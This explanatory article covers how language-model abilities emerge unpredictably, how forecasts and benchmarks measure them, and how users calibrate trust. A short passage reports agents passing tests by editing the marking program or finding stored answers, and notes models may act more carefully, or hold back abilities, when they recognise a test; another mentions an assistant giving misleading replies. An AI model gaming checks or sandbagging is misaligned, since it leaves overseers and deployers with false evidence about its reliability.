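# When to rely on a language model's new abilities: checking outputs and calibrating trust

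## What are unpredictable capability gains and calibrated trust?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to write software, summarise contracts and look up medical questions. An unpredictable capability gain occurs when a new model can do something that its makers did not forecast. Calibrated trust is trust that matches how dependable a system is on the task at hand. An ability that nobody forecast has no track record, so a person who wants to use it has little evidence for deciding how far to trust it.

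### How a language model acquires its abilities

Training starts with a mathematical function that has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set to random values. The developer runs enormous quantities of text through the function. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a whole word or a fragment of one, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Nobody types in rules of grammar or facts about the world. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that programmers specify how the network learns from data but not how it should reach any given result, so a new model's abilities are "discovered, not designed". After this first stage, called pre-training, developers usually refine the model for particular kinds of work, which is called post-training.

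Developers measure a model's progress during pre-training by its loss, which is its average error at predicting text. A common way to compute the loss is to take the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each word, then average these values over the whole text. A word assigned a probability of one half has a loss of one bit, and a word assigned one eighth has a loss of three bits.

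A scaling law is an equation that ties the loss to the resources spent on training. In its simplest form it is a power law:

L(C) ≈ a · C^(−b)

Here C is the amount of computation, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of models they have already trained. On logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line. If b were 0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in computation would cut the loss by about 11%. Similar laws hold for the number of parameters and the amount of training text, provided that all three grow together, since a shortage of one limits the benefit of increasing the others. So before training a much larger model, a developer can train some small ones, fit the line, and estimate the loss the larger model will reach. The loss cannot keep falling along this line forever, because text is never fully predictable, but the line has held over several orders of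 magnitude.

### Predictable averages, unpredictable abilities

Lower loss tends to go with better results across many tasks taken together, but the equation used to forecast loss has no term for a specific task, such as adding numbers or reading an invoice. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) wrote that developers could forecast general performance well but were still surprised by specific abilities and outputs. They treated this combination as the distinguishing feature of the technology. They worked at Anthropic, which develops such models, so they were partly describing their own experience.

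Three-digit addition is the clearest example of this pattern. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters solved less than 1% of the problems, the 13-billion-parameter model solved 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model solved 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models improved similarly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%.

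A smooth average can hide a jump like that because any one task is a tiny part of the text on which the loss is computed. Suppose one word in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that guesses among ten digits has a loss of about 3.3 bits on each of them, compared with almost zero for a model that can add. Learning to add would then lower the average loss by about 0.00003 bits, too little to notice on the curve. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where the seasonal average is easier to predict than the day. Researchers call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolation from the smaller ones did not predict it, though they dispute how much of the suddenness comes from the way they score the tasks.

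Model size is one source of surprise. Another is that a model accepts any text as input, so an ability can go unnoticed until someone asks for it. To demonstrate this, Ganguli and colleagues tested a use they oppose, predicting whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. They gave language models short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and compared the answers with COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. Neither accuracy score is good, but the model came close to a tool built for the task, which was not yet a usual use for language models. The ability also came with a racial bias. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending for Black defendants at 2.21 times the rate for white defendants, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

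Outputs also vary even when the request stays the same. When asked to say something offensive, an assistant built on the same 52-billion-parameter model listed offences by other AI systems and got some details wrong. When the researchers questioned the list, it gave misleading replies.

All of these models are small and old by present standards, and the researchers chose the examples because they were striking. The examples show that surprises occur, but not how often. Better curves have not removed the problem, because abilities no longer come only from pre-training. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements come increasingly from post-training. Some improvements need no training. CSET gives the example of asking a model to "think step by step", which can make it much better at mathematics. Trying to bring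 out a model's best performance in this way is called elicitation. Much also depends on the harness, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and instructions. A model that works through a harness to take a series of actions towards a goal is called an agent, and a new harness can give an agent abilities that the same model did not show in a chat window.

Ganguli and colleagues argue that the predictable side of scaling encourages deployment despite this uncertainty. A developer that can calculate what a given loss will cost, and knows that lower loss brings better products on average, can invest a known sum for a fairly predictable return, which is rare in research. It doesn't need to know which search queries the model will improve, because its income depends on the overall improvement. Scientific interest and prestige are further incentives. About a year after OpenAI announced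 GPT-3, companies in several countries announced a burst of models on the same scale. But a person with a single query can infer little from the average about how well the model will answer it.

### Capability and reliability

A model's capabilities are the tasks it can do at least some of the time under good conditions. Its reliability is how consistently and predictably it does them across repeated runs, reworded prompts and real conditions.

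A model may be able to extract the notice period from a particular scanned lease but succeed in only seven runs out of ten. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%, and the chance that all three succeed is 0.7³, or about 34%. A demonstration that shows the best of three attempts reflects the 97% figure. An office that runs the model once on each lease and doesn't check the output gets a wrong notice period three times in ten on leases like this one.

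Two systems with the same overall score can also fail in quite different ways. Suppose two models each handle 70% of a pile of leases correctly. One is equally likely to fail on any lease, while the other fails on all the handwritten leases and no others. An office can learn to keep handwritten leases away from the second model, but no such rule helps with the first. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about benchmarks for agents, which usually report only average success. It also finds that recent gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability.

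### Trust and reliance

Psychologists and engineers were studying how people depend on machines long before language models existed. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described three ways this dependence can go wrong. Misuse is overreliance, in which an operator depends too much on automation and fails to monitor it properly. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, commonly caused by frequent false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the effects on the people who still work in it. Abuse can in turn lead those people to misuse or disuse the automation.

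Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) supplied the definitions that most later work uses. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, where an agent is any person or machine that acts on someone's behalf. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system delivers. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use it, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow, but an operator may trust a machine and lack the time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis's *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much. A survey of how much employees trust a model therefore cannot establish whether they use it well.

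Lee and See give examples of poorly calibrated trust from ships, aircraft and paper mills. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators instead rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Users over-rely on a language model when they accept its wrong outputs and under-rely on it when they reject correct ones.

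Trust is calibrated when its level matches the system's real capabilities. Lee and See add two further requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution means that a large difference in capability should produce a large difference in trust. A person with poor resolution trusts a mediocre system and an excellent one almost equally. Specificity means that trust should attach to particular functions of a system and shift as conditions change. Someone who trusts "the AI" in general lacks specificity, even if that level of trust happens to be right on average. Specificity matters a good deal for language models because they are jagged, meaning that they perform unevenly across tasks that seem similar or equally hard to people. According to heise online, the International AI Safety Report notes that models that excel in complex settings still fail at simple tasks such as counting objects.

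Calibrated trust is a property of the person using a model, and is easy to confuse with model calibration, which is a property of the model. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Discrimination, also a property of the model, is how well its stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

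Overreliance is also hard to define because users don't know whether an output is right when they decide whether to rely on it. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, uses an example from Fok and Weld in which a person who has historically been right 60% of the time gets advice from a system that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, following the advice is surely sensible, even on the rare occasion when the system is wrong. That occasion counts as overreliance if judged by its outcome, even though the strategy was appropriate. An organisation setting a policy can only choose strategies, so even a good policy can lead people to accept some errors, and it helps to know how many to expect and how much harm they would do.

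### Systems that change under their users

A pilot can watch an autopilot for years and still rely on that experience, because the autopilot's function stays the same. Lee and See name three kinds of information on which people base trust in automation: its performance to date, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers built it for. Each is a weaker basis for trusting a language model. The performance record may come from an earlier release, the process consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote, and the purpose is so general that it excludes almost no task. Passi and colleagues add that the same request can produce different outputs, and that people tend to take fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy.

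People learn how far to trust a model by using it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of how users cope with a model's fabrications, describes a loop in which they try the system, see what happens and revise their trust, becoming more competent each time. But what a user learned about one release may be wrong about the next. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a doctor who, after a year with an AI adviser, has learned that she can trust its recommendations for elderly patients. Suppose an update makes the adviser more accurate overall but introduces new errors for those patients. She will keep accepting its advice about them, and the two together may do worse than before, even though the adviser alone has improved.

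Some evidence suggests that individual abilities can decline between releases of language models. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared three successive releases of Meta's Llama, all with 70 billion parameters, on a panel of 14 test pairs. The two older releases got the sign (positive or negative) right on 92.9% of the pairs and the newest on 71.4%, a difference of three pairs. Another model in the study scored 82.7% on the full set and 71.4% on this panel, so the ranking of the releases could easily be noise. The comparison supports only the modest conclusion that nobody should assume a newer version is better at a given job without testing it on that job.

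Lee himself came to think that the theory needed work. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2021) name increasingly capable automation as one of two trends that call for a reframing of trust. The older definitions still hold up fairly well, though, because Lee and See already asked that trust follow changes in a system over time. The difficulty is that evidence about a language model can go out of date overnight, rather than accumulating as it does for a fixed machine.

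### Two decisions

The developer trains a model and releases it. The deployer uses it in a product or an organisation, such as a hospital, software firm or game studio. One company can do both, and an individual who asks a chatbot a tax question faces the deployer's problem on a small scale.

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to judge it across uses that the developer cannot list. The developer knows how it trained the model and can run many tests, but those tests are better at showing that an ability is present than that it is absent. CSET explains that when testers fail to find a prompt that unlocks some behaviour, a better search may still find one. The commercial case for release, described above, depends on averages.

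The deployer repeatedly faces a narrower decision, which is whether to act on a particular output or kind of output. The deployer knows things the developer does not, especially how much harm a mistake would do. It can also verify outputs by checking them against something other than the model's own assurance, for instance by running the code or opening the cited source. Checking takes time and money, so it is worthwhile only when the model's error rate is above a break-even rate, which differs from one use to another. A firm whose documents are unusual or whose errors are expensive can't decide whether to check outputs based only on a developer's announcement that a model is right 95% of the time.

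Companies that deploy a language model also get abilities they did not ask for. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text-based video game, fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further on new data) for fantasy role-playing. Ganguli and colleagues recount that players found they could get it to discuss any topic with the right inputs. The game therefore gave players access to GPT-3's other abilities as well as its storytelling.

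## How far can anyone predict what a new model will be able to do?

Forecasts for individual tasks have a much poorer record than forecasts of the loss. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of emergent abilities, for which scores stay near the level of guessing until models reach a threshold size, then rise well above it. The threshold depends on the model family. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 reached it at 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion.

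Flat results at small sizes misled specialists too. Even at 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested training a different kind of model. But Google's PaLM later beat guessing at 540 billion parameters without that redesign. Wei and colleagues report a similar threshold for asking a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, which beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters.

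### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Many tests give no partial credit, so an answer with one wrong digit scores the same as gibberish. According to CSET, the three researchers rescored three-digit addition by counting how many digits of each answer needed correcting. By that measure, the models improved smoothly, and the smooth curve predicted the jump in fully correct answers.

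This can happen when an answer takes several steps and all of them must be right. If there are ten steps, and each succeeds with probability p independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance that each step is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On ten-step problems, raising a model's accuracy per step from 80% to 90% more than triples its share of correct answers. Improvement at lower accuracies is hard to see in final answers. A model that gets half the steps right produces a correct answer about once in a thousand attempts, so on a test of 100 questions it has a 91% chance of scoring zero, the same as a model that gets every step wrong.

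Partial credit is useful to a forecaster, but much less useful to a person who needs the whole answer. A payroll total with one wrong digit is still wrong. CSET notes that a model that can almost do a task is not much more useful than one that can't do it at all, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters in practice. A smooth curve for accuracy per step also gives only a rough forecast for the whole task. If a developer predicts 95% accuracy per step on a ten-step task, and the true figure could be anywhere from 92% to 98%, the share of correct answers could be between 43% and 82%.

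The two sides agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can disguise gradual improvement. On six tasks, they found that the loss was improving even in small models whose scores were close to random. They thought scoring only partly explained the jumps, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where errors can't build up over a long answer, and because the loss did not help them predict where a jump would come. CSET adds that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo devised their smoother scores only after others had found the jumps. The US House Science Committee nevertheless wrote that the emergence paper had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis".

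A later review of research on the internal workings of models, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that scoring explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, using the probability a model gave to the right choice and the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the correct answer. Both scores still changed sharply once pre-training loss fell below a certain level.

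### Trends for single tasks

Performance on many tasks follows no clear trend that could be used to predict how a new model will do. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks that an earlier team had used to relate loss to task performance. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend.

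Seemingly minor details of the set-up could also change the shape of the curve. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one project but followed a clear trend in another, which used a different number of answer choices, among other differences. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one project because the models tested covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39% figure comes from one collection of models and tasks, and Lourie and colleagues say better techniques may improve on it. For now, they advise checking that a predictable trend exists for a particular task and set-up before relying on one.

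Capabilities seem easier to predict when the training data stays fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of what researchers can learn about large models from small ones, cites evidence that for models trained on the same data, loss corresponds to capability even when model size and architecture change. Outsiders can rarely use this, because a new release often comes with new training data that the developer doesn't fully describe.

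### The role of chance

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of various sizes on addition, then tested them on longer sums than any in their training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. Models of the same size were identical except for the seed, a setting that determines the random numbers from which training starts. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. Researchers usually train only one model at each size, so they see a sudden jump when the model at one size happens to fall in the failing group and the model at the next size falls in the successful one. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous score, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation here.

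Repeating this with a large language model would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it. They ran further training 80 times, each time starting from the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, with its final layers randomised. When 10% of the new training data came from MMLU, some runs scored close to 0% and others 25% or more. Guessing scores 25%, so the runs near zero had failed to produce answers in the multiple-choice format. Every run of a version three times larger scored about 25% or more. The experiment shows that chance affects whether a model learns a test's format, but it is weaker evidence about the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

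In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten full training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. Some of the smaller models learned to continue a repeated sequence and others never did, but all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The researchers traced the moment of learning to attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model draws on when it computes the next one. When they copied the attention patterns from just after the jump in ability into a version of the model saved just before it, most of the ability appeared.

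These models are thousands of times smaller than current commercial ones. In both studies, the larger models gained the ability more reliably, so chance probably matters most for tasks near the limit of what a model of a given size can learn. But a developer usually trains its largest model only once. If an ability has a 70% chance of appearing at that size, even a perfect forecaster could only predict it with 70% confidence, and one training run can't show whether that forecast was accurate.

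In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) forecast when an ability would appear during a training run, in one narrow case. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers (the design behind most language models) that differed only in their seed. The ability was induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. Before a model can do this, it develops a simpler attention pattern that looks back one token. The models gained induction in almost the same order as they developed the simpler pattern, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would be a perfect match. The pattern gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the run. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

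Howe fixed the forecasting rule in advance and tested it on 20 new runs with two changed set-ups. In 19 of them, induction appeared within the predicted 300-step interval. But the timing did not vary much in the original 30 runs. Induction always appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so always guessing the midpoint would never have been off by more than 875 steps.

The method also failed when Howe tried to break it. In an artificial language where looking back one token is useful in itself, the signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which induction could not develop. Adding a second signal removed the false alarms. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, more than doubled the interval between the warning and the event, so Howe replaced the fixed interval with a proportional one. The largest obstacle to wider use is that people have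 to know what precedes an ability before they can watch for it, and Howe acknowledges that most abilities that worry people have no known precursor.

### Forecasting from proxies

If small models all score zero, a forecaster has no trend to extrapolate. Several newer methods instead use a proxy, a finer measurement that starts to change before the score does.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier by a controlled amount. They show the model part of a worked solution and vary how much of it they reveal. Accuracy rises smoothly with the size of the hint, even for models that score almost nothing without one. The researchers fit a single curve to model scale and hint size together, and the forecast is the value of that curve for a larger model with no hint. The benefit is greatest when there is little else to go on. With scores from only two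 small Qwen2.5 models on competition mathematics, an ordinary curve predicted almost 100% for a larger model that actually scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

Another of their forecasts, across a thousandfold increase in computation, came within 3 points of the true score of 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. This version of the method uses a second, stronger model that has access to the solution and influences the choice of each token. It also depends on averaging over seeds. The mean error was 3.3 points with all the available seeds and 10.2 points with only the original seed at each size, which is roughly what one would expect from the work on random starting points.

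In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) pass an expert's solution through the model and measure how well it predicts each token, for instance how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most probable. A model can do this well long before it can write a solution itself. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, using these measurements roughly halved the average forecasting error, although a simpler predictor was more accurate on five of the ten tasks. The same approach can compare finished models. Across 18 models and six reasoning tests, a combination of these measurements had a mean rank correlation of 0.81 with the real results, compared with 0.36 for loss on general text.

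In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the records of many earlier training runs. The network takes a model's scores from the first fifth of a run and the probabilities the model assigns to individual tokens, and predicts the remaining scores. It also gives a range for each prediction, and its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the true values. Most of the improvement came from the early scores, and about a tenth came from the token probabilities.

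Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied mathematics problems that require models to compose an answer, unlike the 46 tasks that Lourie and colleagues re-examined. They found that forecasts for the Pythia models based on computation were reliable only when the largest model used to make the forecast was trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's computation.

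| Study | What the forecast uses | How far ahead | Average error | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Adrichem and colleagues | Accuracy with partial solutions shown | 1,000 times the computation in the GSM8K forecast described above | Median 4.3 points, compared with 21 for a standard curve | Needs worked solutions; only one of five model families was built for scaling studies |
| Patel and colleagues | How well the model anticipates expert solutions | About 18 times the training | 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 using loss and 5.5 using computation | One model; multiple-choice tasks |
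| Hu and colleagues | Early scores and token probabilities | From 20% of a run to its end | 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve | Classification tasks; training must already be under way |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Computation | About 100 times the computation | Not given in points | One model family; mathematics only |

The error figures can't be ranked against each other, because the tasks, distances and ways of averaging all differ. All the methods need a test that someone has already written, and often the solutions too, so they can't forecast an ability that nobody thought to measure. CSET describes a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks to find out whether language models helped. It is hard to think of a partial-credit score that would have predicted the result for a larger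 model.

### Steady averages

Average scores over many tasks are easier to predict than scores on single tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. Using data to December 2025, it estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score was growing by about 15 points a year. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, so the trend pointed to about 166 for September 2026. OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

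Scores on one test, ARC-AGI-3, changed very differently over part of the same period. The test consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% among leading models. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up. Even someone who knew the index value in advance could not have worked out that score from it.

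An average is easier to predict because errors in the individual forecasts partly cancel out. If forecasts for 40 tasks each had a typical error of 10 points, and the errors were independent, the typical error of the average would be 10/√40, or about 1.6 points. The benefit is smaller in practice because the errors are related, since one change in training method can improve many tasks at once. Trends can also change. Epoch AI found that the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so a forecast made just before the change would have been too low. An individual model, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, can also score above the trend.

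### What tests of a finished model miss

Once a model exists, its developer can test it directly, but a low score may be due more to the test than to the model. Often the test fails to draw out an ability the model has. The Qwen runs that scored close to 0% on MMLU failed at the answer format, so their scores did not measure their knowledge. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes an argument by Lu and colleagues that supposedly emergent abilities result from a mixture of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt. If they are right, a test without such examples will miss some of what a model can do.

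Whether a model appears able to solve a problem also depends on how many attempts it gets. A model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100. The number of attempts can even change which model looks better. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, both by average accuracy and by the chance of at least one success. The two rankings agreed moderately well with five attempts per question and hardly at all with 50. Repeated attempts at long tasks are expensive. The same researchers estimate that a single run of a simulated cyberattack test by the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000 for a leading model.

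Changing the harness can have as large an effect as changing the model. The ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score comes from a standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. The higher one comes from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text it has to work with at each step. A buyer comparing suppliers needs the lower score, while the higher one better shows what the model can do at its best. A company building its own product has a different harness again, and may find that neither score applies.

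Some tests are too easy to show how much a model can do. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A tester can find a model's time horizon only if the model fails enough of the tasks. If it solves nearly all of them, the result is only a lower limit, and two models with quite different abilities can get similar estimates.

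Cheating, by contrast, can make a test overstate an agent's ability. An agent might pass by editing the program that marks its work or by finding a stored copy of the answer. The evaluator then has to decide how to count such attempts. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 50 are honest successes, 30 are failures and 20 are passes obtained by cheating. Its success rate is 70% if the cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out. For this reason, METR gave three figures instead of one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and described them as not robust. The cheating itself also matters to deployers, because an agent that cheats on a test might take shortcuts in paid work.

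A test result also predicts real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Tests often have recognisable features, such as invented company names, unusually tidy files or a question that resembles a published benchmark. A model that responds to those features may be more careful during a test than in ordinary work, in which case the measured error rate will be too low. It may also hold back an ability during a test and show it later. More attempts won't help with either problem if every attempt looks like a test. Deployers are better placed to avoid this because they can test a model on real past cases from their own files.

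### What a deployer can infer from a forecast

An aggregate trend is good enough for planning. If the index has risen by about 15 points a year, a company can expect next year's models to be better on average, and can set aside time and money to test them. But it can't conclude from the average that a model will be able to handle the company's invoices or contracts.

A forecast for a specific task is more informative, but usually too imprecise to settle whether to check outputs. Suppose a developer predicts 94% accuracy on a task, with an error of 4.3 points in either direction, the median that van Adrichem and colleagues achieved. The model's error rate could then be anywhere from 1.7% to 10.3%, and about half of such forecasts would miss by more. If checking is worthwhile only above an error rate of 5%, the forecast can't show whether to check. It also applies only to the developer's benchmark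 and harness, so using the model on the deployer's own documents adds further uncertainty.

Forecasts and test scores are weakest as evidence that a model cannot do something. If a company gives an agent access to its payment system because the agent failed to write working exploits in tests, a better prompt or a new harness could overturn that result. Permissions that block the action are safer because they don't depend on the model lacking the ability.

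The ten-step arithmetic can help a deployer anticipate some jumps in ability. An office whose task has separate steps can score each step as well as the final result. If a model gets 90% of the steps right but only 35% of the whole answers, a fairly small improvement could make it much more useful, so the task is worth retesting as soon as the next release arrives. A task on which the model gets only half the steps right probably needs a larger improvement, though PaLM's success on Word in Context is a reason to keep retesting it.

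## Why does success at one task say so little about the next?

It is much less safe to infer one ability from another in a language model than in a person, because a model's performance varies between tasks that look alike to us. The inference usually works for people. An accountant who can prepare a company's tax return, for example, can almost certainly add up a column of figures. But a model that summarises leases well may still handle rent disputes badly. Its performance also varies between runs of the same task, so one success doesn't guarantee another even when the task is unchanged.

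### The consultants' experiment

Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave this unevenness its best-known name, the "jagged technological frontier", in a paper on an experiment with management consultants. The working paper appeared in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published the final version in March 2026. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from Harvard's D3 Institute, summarises the published results.

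The researchers measured the baseline performance of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a brief lesson in writing prompts. In one kind of assignment, the consultants developed a new product and planned its launch. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced results that human graders rated about 32% higher. Consultants in the lower half at baseline improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%.

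The other assignment was a brand strategy case that required consultants to combine a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes to get the right answer. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews. Consultants without AI got the case right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those with both GPT-4 and the lesson. Harvard's D3 Institute attributes the drop to overreliance, since many consultants followed the model's analysis to the wrong conclusion.

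GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might well solve the brand case. The researchers also chose the two assignments for contrast, so the experiment can't show how often consultants' ordinary work includes tasks where using the model makes their results worse. The more lasting result is that skilled professionals, working on tasks much like their daily ones, could not tell whether the model would help or hurt, even after the lesson in prompting.

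### Measuring jaggedness

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a way to measure how uneven newer models' abilities are. For each task, they calculate how many standard deviations a model scores above or below the human average. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 15 questions, the human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, which is (13.2 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99 standard deviations above average. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across all the tasks. It is zero if the model is above the human average by the same number of standard deviations on every task, or below it by the same number on every task.

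| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 above the human average | 1.02 below | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 above | 0.47 above | 0.91 |

By this measure the newer model is both better and smoother, because it improved most where its predecessor was weak. But Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method, and two tests are far too few to describe a model. The choice of tests also affects the index. A model with perfect scores on both would be 2.50 standard deviations above average in mathematics but 1.57 in visual puzzles, because people find the puzzles easier, and its index would be about 0.47.

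This definition measures jaggedness relative to people. Humans have uneven abilities too, but a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as a typical person would count as smooth, and users could predict its performance from their experience of other people. Morris and colleagues propose comparing a model's measured ability profile with the profile its users perceive, since a large difference would suggest either that users can't access its abilities or that the tests don't resemble real work.

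Some unevenness doesn't show up when a test scores each answer separately. In the Divergent Association Task, a test of creativity, the test-taker lists ten words that are as different in meaning from each other as possible. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026), GPT-5.4 ranked first of 55 models on this test. But when the researchers gave it the task 40 times, it used the word "quasar" in 39 of its lists, and only 98 of its 400 words were different. It kept repeating words even when the researchers raised the setting that makes its word choice more random.

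A comparison of five models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, found the same pattern. Tuning raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4 but cut the number of different words across 40 lists from 296 to 97. Someone who asks once gets a varied list. If 40 employees of a company each ask for ideas, they are likely to get many of the same ones, and nobody would expect that from seeing a single impressive answer.

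### Where the unevenness comes from

One likely reason is that training rewards a skill only where the task needs it. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) built an artificial task with two layers. The lower layer is five sums, and the upper layer is a prediction that depends on only one of those sums and on some information from earlier rounds. Tsiokos trained small neural networks to make the prediction, then used a simple statistical tool to try to read each sum from their internal activity. The tool succeeded 97–98% of the time for the sum the prediction needed, but only 5–10% of the time for the other four.

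A person who could make the prediction could presumably work out all five sums, but the networks had learned one of them well and the rest barely at all. Their average prediction error was tiny, less than 0.0003 bits, yet they put up to a quarter of the probability in the wrong place on sequences that Tsiokos constructed to expose weaknesses. These networks are far simpler than language models, so the experiment shows one way jaggedness can arise, but not that it arises this way in ChatGPT.

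*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why users meet so many of an AI system's weak spots. In the model, all possible tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The system has the correct answers at randomly scattered points and estimates every other answer from the nearest known point on each side. Gans assumes that the correct answers change unpredictably along the line, so the estimate is least certain in the middle of a wide gap between known points.

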